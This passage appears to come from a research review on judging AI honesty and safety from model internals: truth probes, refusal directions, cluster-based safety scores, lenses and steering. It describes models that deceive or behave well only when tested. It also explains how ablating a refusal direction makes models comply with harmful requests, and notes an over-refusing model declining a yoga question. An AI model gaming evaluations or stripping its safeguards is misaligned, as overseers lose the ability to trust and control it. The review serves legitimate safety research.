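The readings should be coherent, meaning that they are logically consistent and don't change when a statement is reworded. If the detector classifies "the cup is to the right of the dog" as honest, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should flag the same model for denying either. It should also work on combined statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

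**Uniformity** means that one way of reading the representation should work across subjects. A detector that works for geography should also work when the model describes its own actions, which is probably where a safety evaluator needs it most. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

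The model should use the representation as beliefs are used, to help determine its output. Researchers can test this by asking a model whether "Paris is in France" is true, altering the supposed truth representation, and checking whether the model becomes less likely to answer "True".

Even a representation that met all four conditions wouldn't by itself show that a model is disposed to lie. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, accurate beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker. A detector has to compare the belief with what the model says, and each comparison covers only one reply. Predicting future lies also requires knowing something about the model's goals.

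A model can deceive without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, studied three open models and found that some reliably deceived by making misleading statements that weren't false. Even a perfect test of whether speakers believe what they say would miss a seller who truthfully mentions a car's new tyres to distract a buyer from its failing brakes.

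### A probe that mistakes denial for dishonesty

A probe can be accurate on its training data while tracking the wrong property. In a simple example, a model's activations have only two dimensions. The horizontal coordinate is 1 when the model answers honestly and −1 when it lies. The vertical coordinate is 3 when its answer is affirmative and −3 when it contains "not".

An evaluator asks the model questions such as "Is Paris in France?", telling it to answer honestly half the time and to lie the other half. Every question happens to have the correct answer "yes". The honest answers are therefore all affirmative, with activation $(1, 3)$, and the lies are all denials, with activation $(-1, -3)$. A common way to build a probe is to subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other:

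$$w = (1,3) - (-1,-3) = (2,6)$$

This is the same direction as $(1,3)$, so we can write the probe's score for an activation $(h_1, h_2)$ as $h_1 + 3h_2$, with positive scores counting as honest. The probe classifies every training answer correctly. Then the evaluator asks whether Berlin is in France.

| Answer | Activation | Score | Probe's verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | (1, 3) | 10 | honest | honest |
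| "Paris is not in France" | (−1, −3) | −10 | lie | lie |
| "Berlin is not in France" | (1, −3) | −8 | lie | honest |
| "Berlin is in France" | (−1, 3) | 8 | honest | lie |

The probe is wrong about both answers on Berlin. The activations contained the information it needed, since the horizontal coordinate alone would have classified all four answers correctly. But negation produced a larger difference in the training data, so the probe gave it three times the weight. If the evaluator had trained on all four kinds of answer, the group averages would have been $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the probe would have ignored negation. However, an evaluator can only correct the training data in this way for confusions they have thought of.

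The same two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), had already found this kind of failure in a real model. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, they rebuilt two kinds of truth probe on LLaMA 30b, an open model from Meta. They trained the first kind on labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested it on a topic left out of training. These probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, depending on the layer. They were right only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of facts from the same set, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing.

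A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been right about 18% of the time, so the negations evidently changed some readings, but far too few. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

Their other probes used no labels. Burns and colleagues had devised a method that takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ and trains a probe $p$ to make

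$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

as small as possible. The left-hand term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the right-hand term penalises a probe for hedging. This amounts to searching for coherence without accuracy. Unfortunately, a probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one makes both terms zero, whatever the facts. At the model's last layer, Levinstein and Herrmann got almost exactly that: an average output of 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, with 55% accuracy. The method includes a step meant to remove the difference between the two grammatical forms, but it didn't work on these sentences.

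Adding more negations might repair such probes. A deeper problem is that many other properties coincide with truth on any set of statements that people can label with confidence. The probe might track whether a statement is commonly believed, or whether it is both true and easy to verify online. The labelled set included the statement that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly true, and a probe that tracked common belief would do well on it. Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives by choosing different statements, but people often dispute the labels of the statements that would best separate truth from common belief.

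Probes were still failing in a similar way three years later. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, collected 8,916 responses, and tested eight probes from earlier research. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so a probe couldn't do well just by recognising the character. The researchers recommend training data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts.

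### Several explanations for one network

Working out the whole mechanism behind a behaviour may not avoid these confusions, because more than one account may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough for nearly every possible explanation to be checked. One of them computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the left input is 1, check whether only the right input is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

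Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first found 85 circuits that always gave the right output when run alone. They then tried to assign a logical operation to each neuron in each circuit, and found an average of about 536 consistent ways to do so per circuit, or 45,543 interpretations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them. They tested each possible match causally by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

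As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models are very large and learn many tasks, so it isn't clear whether the effect of size or of multiple tasks would dominate, and nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits to find out.

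In these experiments, looking for the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. Perhaps it's enough for an explanation to predict behaviour and help people control it.

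That is a good answer for XOR, because there are only four combinations of inputs and every surviving account gives the right output for all of them. It may not be a good answer for a language model, because two accounts that fit every tested request can imply different responses to an untested one. For example, one account might be that the model recognises harm, and the other that it reacts to alarming words. An evaluator who has both accounts knows to test politely worded requests next. Finding several accounts is therefore useful when a test can separate them, but it is a serious problem when they differ only about situations that nobody can safely stage.

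### Where the labels come from

Researchers call a direction in a model's activations "deception" because it separated examples they had already labelled as deceptive from other examples, and the labels usually come from behaviour. The calibration problem is that an internal measure that gets its meaning from labelled behaviour may have the same blind spots as the tests that produced the labels.

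*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie-detection probes on transcripts from the Liars' Bench dataset. The dataset counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This definition is sensible, but it depends entirely on the instruction and the answers. A probe could match these labels by detecting that the model is following an instruction to deceive, and then miss a model that lies without being told to.

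The problem is worst for the models that worried Santos-Grueiro, which behave well only when they are being tested. Every label from testing such a model will be "honest". A probe trained on those labels learns to classify the model's internal state during tests as honest, even if that state contains signs that the honesty is conditional.

Researchers can train models to have known faults, which gives them labels without having to catch a model misbehaving, but they still have to verify that the faults are there. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and verified the beliefs by reading the models' chain of thought. The detector that did best on these models also read the chain of thought, and Cooney attributes part of its success to this way of verifying the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about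 what a model believes.

But an internal measure can detect more than its labels cover. In the example with Paris and Berlin, a probe that happened to find the horizontal coordinate would have caught a kind of lie that nobody had labelled. Burns and colleagues reported that their probes, trained without labels, were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, which suggests that activations can contain correct information that the output leaves out. The labels may only need to be good enough to point researchers to a representation that the model uses widely, although it is difficult to show that they have found one.

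### Transfer, causal tests and agreement

One way to show that a measure tracks a disposition, and not another property that happens to accompany it, is to test the measure in settings that weren't used to build it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* scores each lie probe on up to three further settings, to see whether it detects lying in general or only the type of lie it was trained on. Success in several settings would make a coincidence less likely, because the other property would have to accompany lying in all of them. Of the four models in the study, however, only Llama had data for all three settings. Mistral and Qwen had data for two, and Gemma for one. New settings also need their own labels, which are hardest to get for lies that a model tells on its own initiative and conceals, and these are the lies that matter most.

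Researchers can also use steering as a causal test, but it can appear to confirm a bad probe. Subtracting the probe's direction, $(2,6)$, from the activation for the honest answer about Paris, $(1,3)$, gives $(-1,-3)$, the activation of a lie. If the rest of the network responds to the horizontal coordinate, the model will now lie, and the researcher may conclude that the probe measures honesty.

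Two further interventions would reveal the mistake. Subtracting $(0,6)$ gives $(1,-3)$, which leaves the model honest but moves the probe's score from 10 to −8. Subtracting $(2,0)$ gives $(-1,3)$, which makes the model lie while the probe still scores it as honest, at 8. So researchers have to check whether the reading and the behaviour can each change without the other, as well as whether they can change together. In a real network they don't know the coordinates in advance, so they have to guess which other properties the probe might be measuring and vary those. Even a perfect score on a causal test isn't conclusive, as the 159 matches in the XOR network show.

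Agreement between methods can be stronger evidence than either method alone if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two methods raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. An alarm from one method is eight times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. If the methods err independently, alarms from both are 64 times as likely. If they always raise the alarm together, alarms from both are still only eight times as likely.

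Two probes trained on the same labels are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Even different methods can share a weakness. The probe trained with labels and a probe trained without them that had learned only negation would agree on every question about Paris, and both would then fail on Berlin. Agreement between a probe, an analysis of the weights and a measurement of how the model responds to retraining would be stronger evidence, because a confusion about wording is less likely to affect all three.

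### Perturb, release and measure

These checks mostly concern what a model represents at one moment, whereas a disposition is supposed to last. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, a paper on whether AI systems could have emotions and a stable character, Zare (2026) proposes a way to test whether a disposition lasts. Zare draws on Aristotle's contrast between a person who acts well despite a contrary inclination and one whose feelings and reasons agree. Both may act the same way, and an observer may need to see them under strain to tell them apart.

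Zare suggests putting a model under strain by altering candidate representations. A researcher would keep pushing the model's internal state away from its usual region for some time, then stop and measure whether and how the state returns. One brief push wouldn't be informative, because any system tends to drift back when the disturbance ends. The researcher should also measure recovery in comparable situations that don't repeat the original prompt or reward cue, since either might restore the good behaviour by itself.

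The comparison needs a control, a model that behaves the same way in ordinary evaluations but was made to do so by a different method. For example, developers might have prompted the control to behave well but trained the other model to do so. Or they might have trained the control to respond to signs of evaluation but taught the other model the underlying reasons for good behaviour. If only the model with the supposedly deeper training recovers, its good behaviour has a more durable basis than the control's. If both recover identically, the test has failed to distinguish them.

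Zare hasn't carried out the test, and there are obstacles to doing so. The proposal describes a model's state changing from one interaction to the next:

$$x_{t+1} = F_\theta(x_t, c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the internal state at step $t$, $c_t$ is the context, and $\theta$ stands for the learned weights and anything the system remembers. A chatbot without lasting memory carries almost nothing forward except the text of the conversation and values computed from it. It would therefore recover as soon as a researcher stopped perturbing it and moved it to a new situation, whatever its dispositions. Zare acknowledges that talk of a state returning to its usual region is largely figurative for such systems. The test works better for agents with memory, or when the model has to continue from text it wrote while perturbed.

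Recovery also doesn't show that a model is safe, because a harmful disposition can be at least as stable as a good one. The researcher has to judge separately whether the model returns to a good region. Zare, who applies Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions to emotions, finds that accuracy has no direct counterpart there, because an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate to a situation but not true or false. People have to set the standard of appropriateness. Zare would then identify the good region as the one containing the states that produce responses meeting that standard, so this test would also start from labelled behaviour.

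## Safety scores computed from the geometry of activations

A common starting point for geometric safety scores is the same subtraction that produced the misleading probe in the example of Paris and Berlin. For a set of harmful requests $H$ and a set of harmless requests $N$, where $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for request $x$, it gives the difference-in-means direction:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x)$$

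Suppose activations have only two dimensions. Two harmful requests produce $(5,4)$ and $(7,4)$, which average $(6,4)$, and two harmless ones produce $(2,0)$ and $(2,2)$, which average $(2,1)$. The difference between the averages, $r = (4,3)$, has length 5, so its unit vector is $\hat r = (0.8, 0.6)$. The projections onto $\hat r$ are 6.4 and 8.0 for the harmful requests and 1.6 and 2.8 for the harmless ones, so any threshold between 2.8 and 6.4 separates the two groups.

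A researcher can also use the direction to change the model. Adding $r$ to the harmless activation $(2,2)$ moves it to $(6,5)$, where its projection of 7.8 is typical of a harmful request. Directional ablation does the reverse by subtracting an activation's whole component along $\hat r$. For example, it moves the harmful activation $(7,4)$ to $(0.6, -0.8)$, which has a projection of zero.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ablated and added directions in the activations of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at every layer and at each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, and kept the direction that worked best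 on a small separate set of instructions. Ablating this direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

Even then, the size of the effect depended on the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights and tested the models on 159 HarmBench requests. The seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 complied with 80% of them without a system prompt, but with only 23% under its default one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 63% and 4%. Removing one direction evidently didn't remove everything that could make these models refuse.

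### Recognising harm and refusing it

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the two along different directions. They extracted a harmfulness direction from activations at the user's instruction and a refusal direction from activations at the tokens just after it.

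When Zhao and colleagues steered activations along the harmfulness direction, the model treated harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's internal classification of the request as harmful or harmless. A model could also classify an instruction as harmless internally and still refuse it.

The opposite combination is more worrying. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises the finding that a model can keep representing a request as harmful even when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. The request would still fall in the harmful cluster while the model was answering it. Well-separated clusters may therefore show that a model recognises harm, but not that it will refuse.

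The choice of layer also affects what the score measures. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reports the same general structure in five model families. Two evaluators who computed the same score at different layers could be measuring different mixtures of recognition and refusal. A partial remedy is to compare different groups of prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the average activation for prompts the model didn't refuse from the average for prompts it refused. This targets refusal more directly, but the labels come from the model's behaviour, which brings back the calibration problem.

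A model may also have several refusal directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by starting with a random vector and optimising it to meet three aims: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. The resulting directions had smaller side effects than the difference-in-means direction. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the score of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7.

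They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A concept cone contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of a set of perpendicular vectors $b_i$, apart from zero. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of several dimensions in which every direction affected refusal. Even perpendicular directions weren't necessarily independent, because ablating one at an early layer could change how strongly later layers represented another. Some directions also passed a stricter test of independence, which suggests that more than one mechanism produces refusals. A score based on a single direction could then stay high after another mechanism had failed.

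A geometric difference does not always mean a difference in behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and wrongly refusing more harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features that controls whether the model refuses, while other features affect the style of the refusal.

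### Scoring the distance between clusters

In *Beyond Refusals*, Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025) use the Alignment Quality Index to measure how compact the clusters of safe and unsafe activations are and how far apart they lie, without using a refusal direction. They first combine activations from several layers, using weights they train to separate safe and unsafe examples, and then compute two standard measures of clustering.

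The Xie–Beni index (XBI) divides the spread within clusters by the squared distance between their centres, so a low value means better separation. The Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them and adjusts for the number of points, so a high value means better separation. The final score is

$$\mathrm{AQI} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{\mathrm{XBI}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CHI}$$

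with $\lambda = 0.5$ by default. Borah and colleagues present XBI as a measure of local compactness and CHI as a measure of global separation. But with two clusters of equal size, the two indices contain the same information. Let $n$ be the total number of points, $d$ the distance between the two centres, and $W$ the sum of squared distances from each point to its own centre. Then

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{XBI}} = \frac{n d^2}{W}, \qquad \mathrm{CHI} = \frac{n d^2/4}{W}\,(n-2) = \frac{n-2}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{\mathrm{XBI}}$$

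In the example with four requests, $n = 4$, $d = 5$ and $W = 4$, so $1/\mathrm{XBI}$ is 25, CHI is 12.5 and the index is 18.75. If an evaluator copied each request ten times, the geometry would stay the same, but CHI would rise to 237.5 and the index to about 131. Borah and colleagues rescale their published scores to lie between 0 and 1, but evaluators comparing raw scores have to use the same number of prompts.

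The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. LITMUS, the test set Borah and colleagues built, contains 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe prompts. The safe ones come from a general-knowledge benchmark and include questions like one about the official language of Suriname. The unsafe ones include requests for help sabotaging a car or laundering money. A model could separate these groups by topic without representing harm at all, and one with no safety training might do it well. A harder comparison would pair a request to write a phishing email with a request to explain how to spot one. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that topic or wording could produce spurious clusters.

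In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) provide some evidence of how much easy prompts inflate these scores. They trained probes on nine models and seven safety benchmarks and scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. The best probes reached about 0.955, and a probe built from class averages reached 0.911. On the three benchmarks chosen in advance as the hardest, all methods lost roughly 0.07. Sim and Park attribute much of the high average to prompts whose wording makes the harm obvious. When the hardest benchmarks weren't in the training data, class averages separated their safe and unsafe prompts more reliably than trained boundaries did, which modestly favours simple geometry.

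Borah and colleagues checked the index against scores that GPT-4 gave the models' answers using a rubric. Three versions of Llama-2-Chat 7B scored 0.85, 0.78 and 0.65 on the index and 0.82, 0.75 and 0.60 on the rubric. When the best version was tested again with attack prompts, it scored 0.40 on the index and 0.42 on the rubric. The scores agree closely, but these are only four comparisons within one family of models. Borah and colleagues also describe three cases in which the two scores diverged.

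| What changed | GPT-4 rubric | Alignment Quality Index |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests gained hedging phrases such as "for educational use only" | 0.32 → 0.81 | 0.34 → 0.42 |
| A safety-trained model had further training on ordinary chats | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.85 → 0.68 |
| The model chose its words more randomly | 0.82 → 0.42 | 0.84 → 0.81 |

Borah and colleagues interpret all three as cases where the index is the better guide. The further training on ordinary chats is the most interesting case, because the index fell while the answers looked as safe as before. The fall might be an early warning, or the training might have reorganised the model's activations harmlessly. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether models whose index has fallen go on to fail more often than other models.

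The index is stable under random word choice because it hardly depends on which words the model picks, so this stability is less impressive than it looks. It makes the index reproducible, but if a model gives more harmful answers when it chooses words more randomly, the rubric score should fall, and an evaluator would want to know about those answers.

Borah and colleagues caution that a score of 0.70 in one architecture may not represent the same state of alignment as 0.70 in another. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) offers a possible reason. Teo and colleagues plotted activations for descriptions of positive and negative emotions. The two clusters were distinct in the final layers of models with more than 3,000 dimensions per activation, but overlapped in smaller models. They tested emotion rather than harmfulness because some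 of the small models had no safety-trained version. If harmfulness behaves similarly, a fixed threshold for separation could pass a large model and fail a small one because their activations differ in number of dimensions.

### Following a conversation towards a jailbreak

A single cluster plot treats a request as one point, but many jailbreaks develop over several turns. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, track how a model's activations move during a conversation, without having the model write any replies. The model reads recorded conversations of four kinds:

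- ordinary, harmless conversations
- multi-turn jailbreak attempts
- the harmful request behind each jailbreak, stated plainly and repeatedly
- the same jailbreak attempts with a standard refusal in place of each reply

At each turn, Lin and colleagues record the activation just before the model would reply. They use the harmless conversations to define a region of normal activations, and split every activation $h_t$ into the part this region can reproduce and a remainder $\rho_t$ that points away from it. If $s_t = h_{t+1} - h_t$ is the step to the next turn, the turning angle $\theta_t$ satisfies

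$$\cos\theta_t = \frac{s_t^\top \rho_t}{\lVert s_t\rVert\,\lVert \rho_t\rVert}$$

An angle below 90° means the conversation is moving further from normal activations. Lin and colleagues divide conversations into stages and, at each stage, compare the distributions of angles for two kinds of conversation. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap.

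The safety score is the average of two ratios. The first is the separation between jailbreaks and harmless conversations, divided by the separation between plain harmful requests and harmless conversations. It is high if disguising a harmful request does little to hide it. The second is the smallest separation between jailbreaks and the refusal version at any stage, divided by the largest, so it falls if the separation shrinks sharply partway through.

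Lin and colleagues report that, across more than 40 models and 20 attack strategies, rankings by this score agree with rankings from conventional red-teaming while using under 1% of the tokens and running time. The saving is plausible, since conventional red-teaming uses one model to write attacks, another to answer and often a third to judge. But they count each pass through the model as one token, however much text the model reads, which overstates the saving in tokens. The method also requires attacks written in advance. The model only reads a recorded conversation, so its own replies never affect what happens next.

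The agreement is strongest within selected groups of models and weakens as the pool grows, though it remains statistically significant. Individual models can be badly misranked. In Lin and colleagues' results, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 0.16 on the two quantities (0.08 and 0.24), while Llama-2-7B-Chat averages 0.57. Yet Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the better overall safety score, 80 against 64. An evaluator who applied the same threshold to both models would probably reject the safer one.

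The ranking also depends on which jailbreaks are used to compute it. Lin and colleagues computed it with four collections of attacks and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.54, so if there were no ties, about 23% of pairs switched order when the attacks changed. The ranking is stable enough to sort models roughly, but a developer choosing between two similar versions would want a more stable one.

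Agreement with red-teaming is also an awkward way to validate a score that is supposed to go deeper than red-teaming. If the rankings matched perfectly, the score would be an easier substitute for the tests but would share their blind spots. Where the rankings differ, the comparison can't show whether the score is wrong or has detected something the tests missed. The 0.16 alone is therefore not enough to conclude that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has hidden dangers. Researchers would also need independent evidence of a fault, or a failure that the score predicted before any test found it.

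Lin and colleagues have some evidence on whether the separation between jailbreaks and refusals predicts changes in behaviour. They tracked it while training one model towards safer answers and, separately, towards more harmful ones. During the safer training, the separation changed before the refusal rate did in 74% of runs, typically by about four steps, so it was somewhat predictive of refusals. It was essentially not predictive of unsafe answers, since it changed before their rate did in only 45% of runs and after it in 48%.

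### Comparing a model before and after training

Another approach is to look for what alignment training changed. In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) studied four pairs of models with seven or eight billion parameters. One model in each pair had learned to follow instructions, and the other had also received preference training. For each layer, they applied the model's output matrix directly to the activation $h$ to get a provisional prediction of the next word. They then found the direction $v$ in which a small change to $h$ would most increase the probability of a target word $y$, which starts a reference answer.

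Saha and colleagues call this direction a "belief", while making clear that they don't mean a human-like mental state. If $w_k$ is the output vector for word $k$ and $p_k$ is its provisional probability, working out the gradient gives

$$v = \nabla_h \log p_y = w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

At each layer, the direction points from the average of the words the layer predicts towards the target word. It can turn between layers only if the prediction changes. Saha and colleagues add up the angles it turns through from the first layer to the last and compare the two models' totals.

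Their main score uses a related calculation on the activations themselves. They compute a matrix $M$ of covariances between the features at one layer and the features at the next, and take the size of

$$S = \frac{M - M^\top}{2}$$

If feature 1 varies with the next layer's feature 2 exactly as feature 2 varies with the next layer's feature 1, the two entries cancel. The remainder reflects something like a rotation between layers. But under this formula, doubling every activation would quadruple the score without changing any directions, so a larger score doesn't necessarily mean more rotation.

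After preference training, the score rose by 1.74 for prompts about normative concepts such as justice and by 1.47 for prompts about factual ones. The concept with the largest rise was war, which the dataset classes as factual. The measure also distinguished safe from unsafe prompts with a ranking accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.64 for a simple distance between the two models' activations. These prompts came from LITMUS too, so topic may account for some of that accuracy.

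Saha and colleagues compared a model with itself as a check and got a difference below 0.0001. This rules out numerical error, but any further training would probably change a model's activations by more than that. A better control would be a copy with the same amount of extra training on recipes or computer code. Even a change specific to preference training wouldn't show that the model had become safer, because training it to prefer harmful answers might reorient its activations just as much. MENTIS is more useful for finding what training changed than for deciding whether a model is safe.

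### Turning activations into words

Applying the output matrix to an intermediate activation ignores what the remaining layers would do to it. Suppose the output matrix scores the word "phishing" by the activation's first coordinate and "sorry" by its second. Applying it to an intermediate activation of $(1,3)$ would rank "sorry" first. But if the remaining layers swap the coordinates, the final activation will be $(3,1)$, which ranks "phishing" first.

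The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced, corrects for this. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change to the activation $h_\ell$ would change the activation $h_L$ at the last layer. They average this effect over many passages of text to get a matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

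They multiply an activation by $J_\ell$, apply the model's usual final steps, and read off a ranked list of words. In the example, $J_\ell$ would be the matrix that swaps the coordinates. In a real network, the later layers do different things in different contexts, so the average only approximates what they do for any one request.

Yang and colleagues used this lens in *DANGERLENS* to compare models with and without a harmful training history. They fitted it to each model separately on 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Fitting it requires no labels for safe or unsafe behaviour, which is an advantage over a probe, but someone still has to decide which of the resulting words are dangerous.

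The pairs came in three sizes, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and after safety training all the models refused nearly every HarmBench request. The harmful training and the safety training used 1,000 examples each, but the harmful training updated the weights 250 times, in batches of four, and the safety training only about 16 times, in batches of 64. It would be unsurprising if 16 updates left traces of the previous 250. A commercial developer's safety training would normally be much more extensive and might leave fewer traces.

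Yang and colleagues then gave each model 800 harmful requests, 100 in each of eight categories such as cyber abuse, self-harm and economic crime. They applied the lens at four points in each answer, from the first word to three-quarters of the way through, and kept the top 20 words. For their main figures, they averaged over layers between 45% and 90% of the way through the network.

Another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judged the words. It was given only the request, the request's category and one candidate word, not the model and layer the word came from or that model's answer. It first rated whether the word named something concrete and relevant. In a separate pass, it classified the word's role. Harmful goals and means counted towards the score, but other roles, such as safety measures, did not. A human annotator confirmed 107 of 110 terms that the judge had rated as explicit hazards.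 This supports the relevance ratings, but the audit didn't cover the roles, which also affect the final count.

The models with a harmful history averaged 0.072 more dangerous words per list at the smallest size, 0.106 more at 4 billion parameters and 0.066 more at the largest size. The gap at 4 billion parameters is one extra word in about every nine lists, or half a percent of the places on them. The gap was larger at some layers, peaking at 0.255 near the middle of the 4-billion-parameter network. It also varied by category, and at the largest size the models with a clean history had more dangerous words for cyber abuse and for abuse aimed at people's identity.

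Each of these averages comes from only three training runs. A 95% confidence interval from three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the gap of 0.106 would be distinguishable from zero only if the standard deviation between runs were below about 0.043. Yang and colleagues also give intervals based on resampling the prompts, such as 0.049 to 0.198 for one run of the four-billion-parameter pair. That interval shows that the gap in that run didn't depend on a few unusual prompts, but not how much the gap would change if someone trained the pair again.

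The gap also depends on the lens. For one run at each size, Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement without the Jacobian correction, and again with a single lens they had fitted to the model before this training.

| Lens | 0.5 billion | 4 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to each model separately | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| No correction for later layers | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
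| One lens for both models | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |

Eight of the nine gaps are positive and the ninth is close to zero, so the direction of the result is fairly consistent. The size of the gap, however, depends on the correction used. For the same pair of four-billion-parameter models, it is nearly six times as large with the shared lens as with no correction. This makes it hard to set a threshold for a single model of unknown history, because an evaluator would first need to know how many dangerous words a clean model of the same design produces with the same lens.

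It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the harmfulness of the earlier training. The models with a harmful history had more training and saw the same 1,000 prompts twice. A third model that first learned harmless answers to those prompts, in the same small batches, would help separate the effect of harmful content from that of extra training. The wording of the models' answers could also contribute, because three of the four readings come from partway through an answer. If one model's refusals mention the crime more often, related words may appear in its lists for that reason.

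## Evidence from perturbing activations and weights

An evaluator can measure how close a refusing model is to complying by disturbing the model and finding how large a disturbance it takes to end the refusals. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal quantity is above 3. On the same harmful request, one model might reach 8 and another 3.1. Both refuse, but lowering the quantity by 0.5 would make only the second model comply. Reading the activations, as Yang and colleagues did with their lens in *DANGERLENS*, would reveal this margin directly only if the evaluator knew which quantity mattered, and usually nobody knows.

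### What to compare a perturbation with

Almost any disturbance can weaken a model's safety training a little. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reported that steering models in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, a range revised to 1–13% in a later version. If an evaluator steers a model along a "deception" direction and gets 10% harmful compliance, the result may have nothing to do with deception. The evaluator has to compare it with the results of steering in random directions by the same amount.

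Comparison with a random vector can't rule out every confusion. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%. The paper links such effects to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. For example, a vector of length 10 whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.3 moves an activation three units away from refusal, whatever concept the vector is named after. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random vector of the same length would typically move it only about 0.14 units either way. The random vector would therefore have little effect on refusal even if self-awareness played no part in the increased compliance.

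The evaluator also needs to apply the same push to an unaltered base model, because some models give way easily whatever their history.

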